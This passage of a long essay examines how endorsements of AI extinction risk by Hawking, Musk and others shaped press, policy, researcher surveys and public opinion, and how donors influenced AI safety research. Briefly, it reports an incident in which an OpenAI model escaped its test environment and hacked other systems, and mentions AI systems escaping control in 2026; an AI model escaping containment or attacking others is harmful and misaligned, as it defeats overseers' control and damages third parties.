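The same researchers were willing to sign a more definite demand when they believed in it. In July 2015 FLI published a second letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, according to Conn. They included LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig, Demis Hassabis and six past presidents of AAAI. FLI did not ask them that year to sign an equally definite statement about superintelligence, so nobody knows how many would have refused.

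The January letter was compatible with opposing views on whether superintelligent AI threatened humanity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and was fifteenth on FLI's list of signers, polled AI researchers in 2016 and wrote an article headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Russell, who was first on the list, replied with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had focused on surveys and ignored Bostrom's reasoning.

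## How far the endorsements changed press, policy and expert opinion

In 2016 Etzioni and Russell disagreed about how worried AI researchers were. Survey teams have since asked thousands of them, and others have studied newspapers, government documents and public opinion. Attention to AI risk clearly grew after 2014. It is much harder to tell how much of that growth the endorsements caused, because AI was improving quickly in the same years.

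### Newspapers and Twitter

The longest record of press coverage comes from the *New York Times*. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *Times* articles, from January 1986 to May 2016, and found just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was that people might lose control of powerful AI systems.

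The share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. But coverage of AI began rising steeply in late 2009, almost five years before Musk's first warning, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fast and Horvitz did not know what caused the rise, but they noted that it followed the revival of neural networks and the front-page story about the AAAI panel, which Horvitz had chaired. They also quoted that story as an example of the fear of losing control, although most of the panel thought the fear was exaggerated.

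A 2015 article in the data names Musk and Hawking as people who worried about machines that make decisions without morality. Reporters evidently found the names useful when writing about danger, but nobody can say how many of those articles they would have written anyway.

The trend also rests on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could shift the result for any one year. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if one of its three readers ticked the concern. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. They also trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs and used it to find a similar rise in the same fear in Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. That makes the trend more believable, though Reddit's users were not typical of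 the public.

The best evidence that the famous warnings changed public discussion comes from Twitter. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) examined tweets from 2007 to 2018 and found that people who linked AI with risk mostly meant existential risk. Linking AI with existential risk became common after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk talked about "summoning the demon" and Hawking spoke to the BBC. Neri and Cozman attribute the change to experts who took a public position, because no AI disaster had happened that could explain it.

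This timing is much closer than anything in the newspaper study. However, the word "experts" overstates Musk's and Hawking's expertise in AI, and tweets show what people are discussing rather than what they believe. For example, someone mocking Musk's remark about a demon was also linking AI with the end of the world. Neri and Cozman did not trace how the idea spread between accounts, so their study doesn't show whether people got it from Musk and Hawking or from somebody else.

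### Government documents

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019) uses the term "expanding expert" for a person eminent in one field who comments with authority on another. The article sets out a chronology of such people's press statements about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traces their warnings into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. It finds that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommends that governments include them.

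AI researchers were not missing altogether, since Russell had co-written Hawking's article, but the headlines left him out, which rather supports Galanos's point.

The famous warnings about superintelligence helped bring the question to the Obama administration, but officials set it aside, much as the AAAI panel had done. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the administration's October 2016 report, discussed superintelligence and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy.

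Galanos later interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. In a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) argues that influential people with no technical knowledge of AI had shaped both public perception and government policy by presenting AI either as the solution to most problems or as the end of humanity. The specialists said that such hype could harm their research, because people would expect or fear more than they could deliver. But many of them admitted that they too exaggerated a little to win funding, so bringing more experts into the debate would not have rid it of exaggeration.

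By the time Galanos finished the thesis, governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field that had little to do with replicating human intelligence. If that is right, the endorsers of 2014 helped get AI onto the agenda but did not persuade governments of their actual claim. The interviews can't show how much the endorsers helped, because the 25 researchers, all in one country, could describe how the debate felt to them but did not see ministers making decisions.

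Hawking, at least, is still quoted on AI. Years after his death, the chair of the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened a session on AI by referring to something Hawking had said about it. Such a quotation doesn't change the law, but few AI researchers could expect to be quoted in this way.

### What AI researchers answered

Nobody carried out a large survey of AI researchers before the warnings of 2014. The closest is Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, which is hard to use because people who already found the subject interesting were overrepresented, and they were also more worried. The survey covered 549 people in four groups, only one of which was the most-cited AI scientists, and 170 replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford, but 10% among members of a Greek AI association. On average, respondents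 gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would be an existential catastrophe, more than twice the figure for the most-cited scientists.

Katja Grace's AI Impacts has since run several larger surveys. The first, in 2016, approached 1,634 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In the same survey, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

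*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some of them were asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was again 5%.

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) in the summer of 2024, first reported in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), gave a very different impression. The team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only about 3% named existential risk. The most common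 worry was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

| Survey | People approached | Replies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549, in four groups | 170 | How good or bad would human-level AI be? | Mean of 18% for existential catastrophe |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 1,634 conference authors | 352 | How good or bad would human-level AI be? | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" |
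| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at leading AI conferences and a journal | 2,778 | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% |
| UCL, 2024 | 99,516 authors of online papers | 4,260 | What one thing most worries you? | 3% named existential risk |

The two most recent results can both be right. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity but be nearly certain that it will spread misinformation. If asked for a single main worry rather than a probability of extinction, that researcher may well name misinformation. The UCL figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it does not show that the rest considered it impossible.

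The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put fears about "alignment and control" (4%) and the disempowerment of humanity (1%) in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk would give at most about 8%, since one answer could belong to more than one category. That is still a small minority, but more than twice the figure in the team's summary. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% gives an incomplete picture, and thinks that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream.

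Wording affected the answers even within one survey. In 2023, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Because a small change of wording can double the median, the 5% figure is not a precise measurement of what the field believes.

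Survey results also depend on who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey. She suspected the people who answer such emails are more junior, or especially keen to have their say. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors would probably have had other priorities.

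The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to an almost identical question, asked before the event began, was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. These people had chosen to attend an evening event about extinction, so their answers don't represent the views of any wider group.

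The UCL survey has the same problem in a milder form. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Their sample was also broader than the AI Impacts one and included scientists who only use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. These groups may have had less reason to think about superintelligence.

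Each team also has its own view. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts surveys, and they object to treating researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future. They also think that talk of extinction distracts policymakers from harms that already worry the public. These views probably influenced which questions each team asked, but they don't make the answers wrong.

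The surveys provide little evidence that famous endorsers changed researchers' minds about the danger itself. The median researcher gave about the same answer in 2023 as in 2016, although both the warnings and the technology had become far more prominent. Support for safety research did grow, and by 2023 about 70% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, up from 48%. This was roughly the goal of the 2015 open letter, but ChatGPT is at least as good an explanation for the increase.

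The endorsements also did not teach many researchers the advocates' argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Bostrom's paperclip machine makes little sense without this idea. But 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many experts had apparently absorbed the conclusion without the reasoning, as one would expect if they had picked it up from headlines.

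### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An experiment could measure how much an endorser's name changes opinion by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning under different names. One group would see it attributed to Hawking, another to Russell and a third to an unknown programmer, and any difference in their answers would be due to the name. There seems to be no large published experiment of this kind on extinction from AI.

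The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, has come fairly close to measuring how endorsements affect public opinion. In December 2022 and April 2023, it showed news items about AI to groups of 50 people. It asked them before and after to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, then counted how many people added AI to their list or moved it up.

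In the April results, speakers with higher standing in AI did not raise awareness in more people. Awareness rose in 48% of the people who watched Russell on CNN and in 48% of those who read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. It rose in only about 30% of those who read a Fox News article about a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a much more eminent AI researcher than Yudkowsky. The Observatory attributes the difference to trust in the outlets. More than 80% had at least some trust in CNN and *Time*, compared with fewer than two-thirds for Fox News. If that is right, Yudkowsky, who once had only his own website and mailing lists, benefited from the magazine's prestige.

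In the December round, a CNN clip about Hawking's warning did much better than Russell's interview on the same channel did four months later. The clips differed in length, wording and date as well as speaker, so the result doesn't show that Hawking's fame persuades people better than Russell's knowledge. With 50 people per group, a result of 48% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so even the gap between *Time* and Fox News could be due to chance.

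In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tried something similar with small groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings by Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the names with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this account was much more persuasive than the names.

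The firm tested the script in focus groups, changed other parts of it between rounds, and gave no figures for the difference in its summary. The result still makes sense, because listeners who distrust Musk can ignore his warning that something might happen, but an incident has already happened whatever they think of him.

The subject of a warning also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. A famous speaker who talks about extinction may be starting with the least promising subject.

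An endorsement can also damage the endorser. The best evidence comes from the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang later told a randomly chosen half of a large sample of Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles about vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement affected anyone's opinion of either candidate.

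That result probably does not apply well to 2014. *Nature* had taken sides in an election, whereas Hawking was talking about a danger on which neither American party had a position. Someone who thought he was wrong about AI had no political reason to resent him.

The *Nature* finding may apply better to AI risk now. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If the subject continues to divide people this way, a scientist who takes a public position on it may lose some trust, as *Nature* did.

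### The signers of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In 2023 eminent AI researchers signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, which was much stronger evidence of that risk than the endorsements of 2014. None of the three famous men who gave those earlier endorsements worked on AI. Many AI researchers signed the 2015 letter, but it did not commit them to any claim about extinction. Bengio, who signed in 2023, had been a doubter in 2015 and changed his mind after seeing what ChatGPT could do. A former doubter's endorsement is stronger evidence than one from someone who always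 believed, because the doubter would probably have stayed silent if nothing had changed.

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. They supported the statement and he rejected it. LeCun knows as much about neural networks as they do and considers the probability of such a catastrophe effectively zero. For an outsider, this two-to-one split among the three best-known pioneers of deep learning is more informative than the total number of signatures.

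The company heads' signatures are harder to interpret. They had seen systems that the public had not, so they knew things that Hawking could not have known. But they also had an interest in the outcome. Saying that AI might be powerful enough to end humanity suggests that their products are powerful, and strict rules could be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. On the other hand, few industries promote their products by warning that they might be deadly. The statement did not oblige the company heads to do anything, and they went on building larger models, so their signatures were weak evidence of concern. Musk's $10 million donation in 2015 was stronger evidence because it cost him money.

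The statement reached governments more directly than anything from 2014. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the whole discussion, report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its extinction warning to the European Parliament that September. A year later the Commission chose Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

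Bareis and colleagues go too far when they add that Peter Thiel's political connections helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Thiel was associated with the cause in 2006, but he did not represent it twenty years later, when he was attacking the people who warned about the risk.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 70% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement when they read it and 11% disagreed. They may have agreed without being persuaded by Hinton or Bengio, since it is easy to agree that preventing extinction should be a priority. Americans also do not automatically defer to AI experts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publicised research in 2025 showing that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general. In a survey the Future of Life Institute published that year, the sources adults trusted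 on AI safety included university AI researchers, but one in five adults trusted nobody.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. The heads of the leading AI companies did not, although they had acknowledged in the earlier statement that AI might cause extinction.

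The other signers in 2025 were a much odder mixture than those of 2023, and included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Prince Harry's signature is even weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do than Hawking's warning. But the statement also made the political demand that nobody build such a machine without the public's consent, and people can have an opinion on that without knowing about AI. Listing both Bannon and prominent Democrats was a way to show that the demand was not confined to one party.

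### Public concern and progress in AI

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There are good reasons not to credit the early endorsers with this level of concern.

Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans in 2015 and again in early 2023 how worried they were that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence. In 2015, soon after the warnings from Musk, Hawking and Gates, 44% were at least somewhat worried and 55% were not. By 2023 the proportions had reversed. Nobody had asked the question before 2014, so the warnings may have raised the 2015 figure from something lower, but they did not produce a majority.

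People who express worry when a pollster raises the subject may hardly think about it otherwise. The Existential Risk Observatory gets a better idea of what people have in mind with an open question that asks them to list possible causes of extinction and doesn't mention AI. In December 2022, eight years after Hawking's BBC interview, only 7% of Americans named AI. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The samples are small, and the Observatory warns against taking the 34% too literally. But a fivefold increase in under four years is too large to be explained by sampling error, and nearly all of it came after the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

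The Observatory suspects that the growth in 2026 came from faster progress in AI, that summer's incidents with AI systems that escaped control, and news coverage of both. This guess fits what Engagious found in its focus groups, and it fits the YouGov figures better than an explanation based on the early endorsements. Liberals and conservatives could hear Hawking's warning equally easily in 2014 and were about equally concerned in 2023, so the warning can't easily explain a later rise only among liberals.

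Progress in AI is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation, even for the earlier period. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few months before Hawking's article. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. The *New York Times* data end two months later. Any comparison of public opinion in 2015 and 2023 spans both AlphaGo's win and the release of ChatGPT. The endorsers were also responding to the technology. Musk had invested in DeepMind before he warned the public about AI, so some of what looks like his influence may be DeepMind's.

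The endorsements and the technology could also have had a combined effect. When ChatGPT appeared, reporters already had a well-known story to fit it into and institutes at Cambridge and Berkeley to call for comment. Without the events of 2014 and 2015, they might have treated it mainly as a threat to jobs and homework. No survey can test this, because there is no comparison country where ChatGPT came out without Hawking's earlier warnings. Films had also told much the same story long before, and when Engagious told its groups about the escaped model, participants brought up *2001* and *Terminator*.

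Americans in 2026 report more worry about people misusing AI than about the danger Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted them to fear. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September results that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity by itself. The UCL team had found the same order of priorities among AI researchers two years earlier.

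## Donors and the independence of research

The institutes that warned the public about AI relied on very few donors. Thiel supplied more than a third of the Singularity Institute's income in 2010–11, and later organisations relied on Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy. There is no sign that any of these donors told a researcher what to conclude. But donors can affect an organisation's analysis without giving orders if their gifts are large enough to shape what it can do.

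Donors choose which questions to fund, and researchers may avoid criticism that could cost them a grant. Donors and researchers may also work, invest or live together, which makes it harder for them to judge each other. If a donor is disgraced, people may distrust research that the donor had no part in.

| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Patrons steer the choice of questions | Researchers change subject when a funder arrives or leaves |
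| Researchers hold back criticism | Withdrawn drafts, or anonymous opinions that differ from published ones |
| Overlapping roles bias decisions | Funders favour friends over equally good strangers |
| A donor's disgrace damages the research | Readers or institutions reject work because of who paid for it |

FHI's early work on human enhancement and insurers' models, which it did partly for the money, is a clear example of funders steering research. Donors who cared about AI risk later freed the institute from such projects. They also steered its research, but towards questions its staff already wanted to study.

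### Musk and the founding of OpenAI

In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million for AI safety research. That December he and Sam Altman launched OpenAI, a non-profit that would build advanced AI. Musk was now backing both safety research and a laboratory that safety researchers might criticise.

Musk had first tried to buy DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a history of the company in 2026, told the story at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch. Musk had told Demis Hassabis that his project was the most important in science, because people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. Hassabis rejected his bid because Musk had no serious computing power at the time, and sold the company to Google in early 2014.

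DeepMind still tried to involve Musk in overseeing its work. He and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, heard DeepMind's plans, and then backed a competitor. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because they had used what they heard to "double-cross him". Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and did not speak to Altman, so his account may favour Hassabis. Whoever was right, DeepMind had asked two rich outsiders to supervise it, and nothing stopped them from backing a competitor.

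The founders' emails, made public through a later lawsuit, show how much power they meant to give to patrons. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a governing group of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. None of the five was an AI researcher. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the group would decide what that meant in doubtful cases. Musk agreed, but the group did not end up governing OpenAI.

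Altman had also been planning a public letter on regulation. He suggested delaying it until the laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off it. He may have been right that more people would support the letter by then, but the delay meant timing a call for limits on AI to suit people who were about to build it.

In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned Musk, who was funding OpenAI, that publishing AI code openly would not make AI safe and might make it more dangerous. The writer pointed him to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* Musk forwarded the warning to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. But he said that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed.

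There is little sign that Musk's earlier gift kept researchers from questioning his new venture, OpenAI. Bostrom's institute had won the largest of the grants Musk financed, but in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) Bostrom argued that openness, the idea OpenAI was named for, could worsen a race in which competitors take more risks to get ahead. He weighed the benefits of openness as well as its costs and did not attack Musk.

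The need for money had a more visible effect on OpenAI itself. In July 2017 Sutskever listed four requirements for being in the business of building safe general AI, none of them safety research: the best results in the field each year, about eight times as many processors, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. OpenAI (2024) published this email in a post arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. By its account, he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and resigned as co-chair in February 2018 after the others refused. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. The post gives only OpenAI's side, since the company was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit and chose which emails to include.

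Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment in 2015 and told his colleagues that he would cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He later sued, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a shared plan to keep it a non-profit. OpenAI denied promising to remain one forever. One of its lawyers argued that Musk had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

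On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original promises (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

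The trial therefore did not settle what a donor can demand when a charity changes course, but it did show the power a patron has by leaving. Altman testified that Musk had put OpenAI in "a very difficult place". By the time he testified, OpenAI had found investors who valued it at $852 billion and who, unlike donors to the original non-profit, could expect a return.

### Tallinn on both sides

Tallinn funded both AI companies and their critics for many years. He backed DeepMind and Anthropic, and Kahn reports that he was also an early backer of OpenAI. He also funded MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI, which all warned about what such companies were building.

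According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He has also said that his policy is to invest and give away the proceeds, but admitted that this works badly if time is short, because shares in private companies are hard to sell.

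A weakness of the displacement argument is that a worried investor does little harm only when the company can easily raise money elsewhere, and then the founders have no need to listen to that investor. An investor whose money the company needs has influence but also makes it possible to build the dangerous technology. Tallinn's small stake in DeepMind let him hear what was happening and talk to the founders, but not overrule them. He now thinks the plan failed. He told Semafor that there was a "dissonance" between people's private concern and their public efforts to avoid doing anything about it.

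Tallinn's investments gave him a reason to want the critics to be lenient with the companies, but his actions suggest that he did not act on it. In March 2023 FLI called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn signed the letter, although a pause would have applied to Anthropic too. MIRI, which has also received his money, wants all such development to stop.

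Still, readers need to know about the overlap. FLI publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+. An outside panel set the grades, and there is no evidence that Tallinn influenced them. But a reader who learned of his shares only afterwards might reasonably wonder whether they affected the result, and FLI could not easily prove that they didn't.

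### Open Philanthropy's share

Open Philanthropy raises a different problem because it became much larger than other donors. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. The figures below show how its role grew, though they are not all measured in the same way.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's contribution | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million to FLI's grant programme | About a sixth of the round |
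| 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI over three years | Musk's gifts to OpenAI came to $38 million |
| 2017–18 | £14.9 million to FHI | About three times FHI's main sources of income in its first decade |
| 2024 | More than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety | Estimate by Benjamin Todd |

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published his estimate in December 2024. It leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams. The writer Stephen McAleese estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety in total. Independent researchers therefore had few other sources of funding if Open Philanthropy turned them down or stopped supporting them.

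Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote, in explaining its grant to OpenAI, that it often hesitated to provide too high a proportion of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding but less comfortable with its share at other AI risk organisations. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it was working with donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna.

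Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's earlier AI safety grants combined, according to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, on terms that put Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board and gave him joint oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from anything the money would buy. It hoped, among other things, that working with a leading laboratory would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk.

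Hoffman thought OpenAI gained legitimacy too. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously approval from a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. That was a natural reading in 2017, when people believed OpenAI had $1 billion in backing. But Musk turned out to have given only $38 million, so $30 million was probably a large sum for OpenAI, and it could have wanted both the money and the approval.

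Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important laboratories, so at least two of those advisers had a personal interest in the judgement. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation of the grant before publication.

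These disclosures are unusually frank, and they allow outsiders to criticise the grant in detail. They show that the people who decided on the grant were not independent of the people who received it, but not that the decision was wrong. Someone with good judgement and no ties to OpenAI might have made the same decision. Open Philanthropy predicted that OpenAI was fairly likely to become extraordinarily important if powerful AI came sooner than expected, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later.

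It is harder to tell whether the board seat made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, but does not seem to have published an answer. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter pointed out that it is hard to establish what any board member changed. Another recalled that Altman had been relaxed, more like someone extending an invitation than making a sale. If so, the seat may have brought less influence than its price suggests.

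Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela and Dario Amodei left the company to start Anthropic, which he joined in 2025. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the formal power that Open Philanthropy had wanted for people who cared about safety, but it was not enough against the company's investors and employees.

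### Bankman-Fried and Musk as liabilities

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second donor as rich as the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund that February to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June they had committed about $132 million. They let more than 100 outsiders choose some of the grants, but all the money came from the same fortune.

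FTX collapsed in November. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Researchers lost grants they had planned around, and those who had already received money had to consider whether they could keep it. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, returned $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers. Open Philanthropy, on which the field now depended more heavily, paused most of its new grants in this area while it worked out how much less money would be available.

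This financial damage is well documented, but damage to the credibility of the research is harder to find. Bankman-Fried's fraud was not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since he could have stolen from his customers either way. But some people had taken AI risk more seriously because a brilliant young billionaire was funding research on it. They had reason to drop that added confidence, and opponents had an easy way to mock their remaining concern. There seems to be no study of how many people changed their minds.

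Musk became a liability in a different way. After FLI published its March 2023 letter, Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was its main funder, according to the European Union's register of lobbyists. Musk had signed the letter and, according to OpenAI, started his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Critics could therefore suggest that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. FLI had to answer for his commercial interest, although most of the other signers had no such interest.

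Musk then spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election and worked in the new administration for several months. His politics may have embarrassed particular institutes, but there is no sign that they turned his opponents against the idea of AI risk. Liberals are the group whose worry grew in YouGov's polls, and they were more receptive than conservatives to Engagious's script citing Musk.

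### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint about self-censorship came before either scandal. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, the former FHI scholar, and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, which argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combined transhumanism with the views that the long-term future matters most and that a larger total of happiness is always better.

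Cremer and Kemp objected mainly to the usual definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. To apply it, a researcher needs some idea of what those prospects are. Someone who hopes for trillions of people living among the stars could count a peaceful world that never develops advanced technology as a catastrophe, while many other people would be content to live there. Cremer and Kemp wanted to study human extinction separately from any vision of the future, and to give a wider range of people a say in which risks are acceptable. They pointed out that the few people making these judgements were not representative of the people they hoped to protect.

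This argument is stronger against the definition than against the warnings about AI. Someone can reject every utopian idea and still not want a machine to kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp did not claim otherwise, and both thought studying extinction was important.

Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some people who read drafts had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified.

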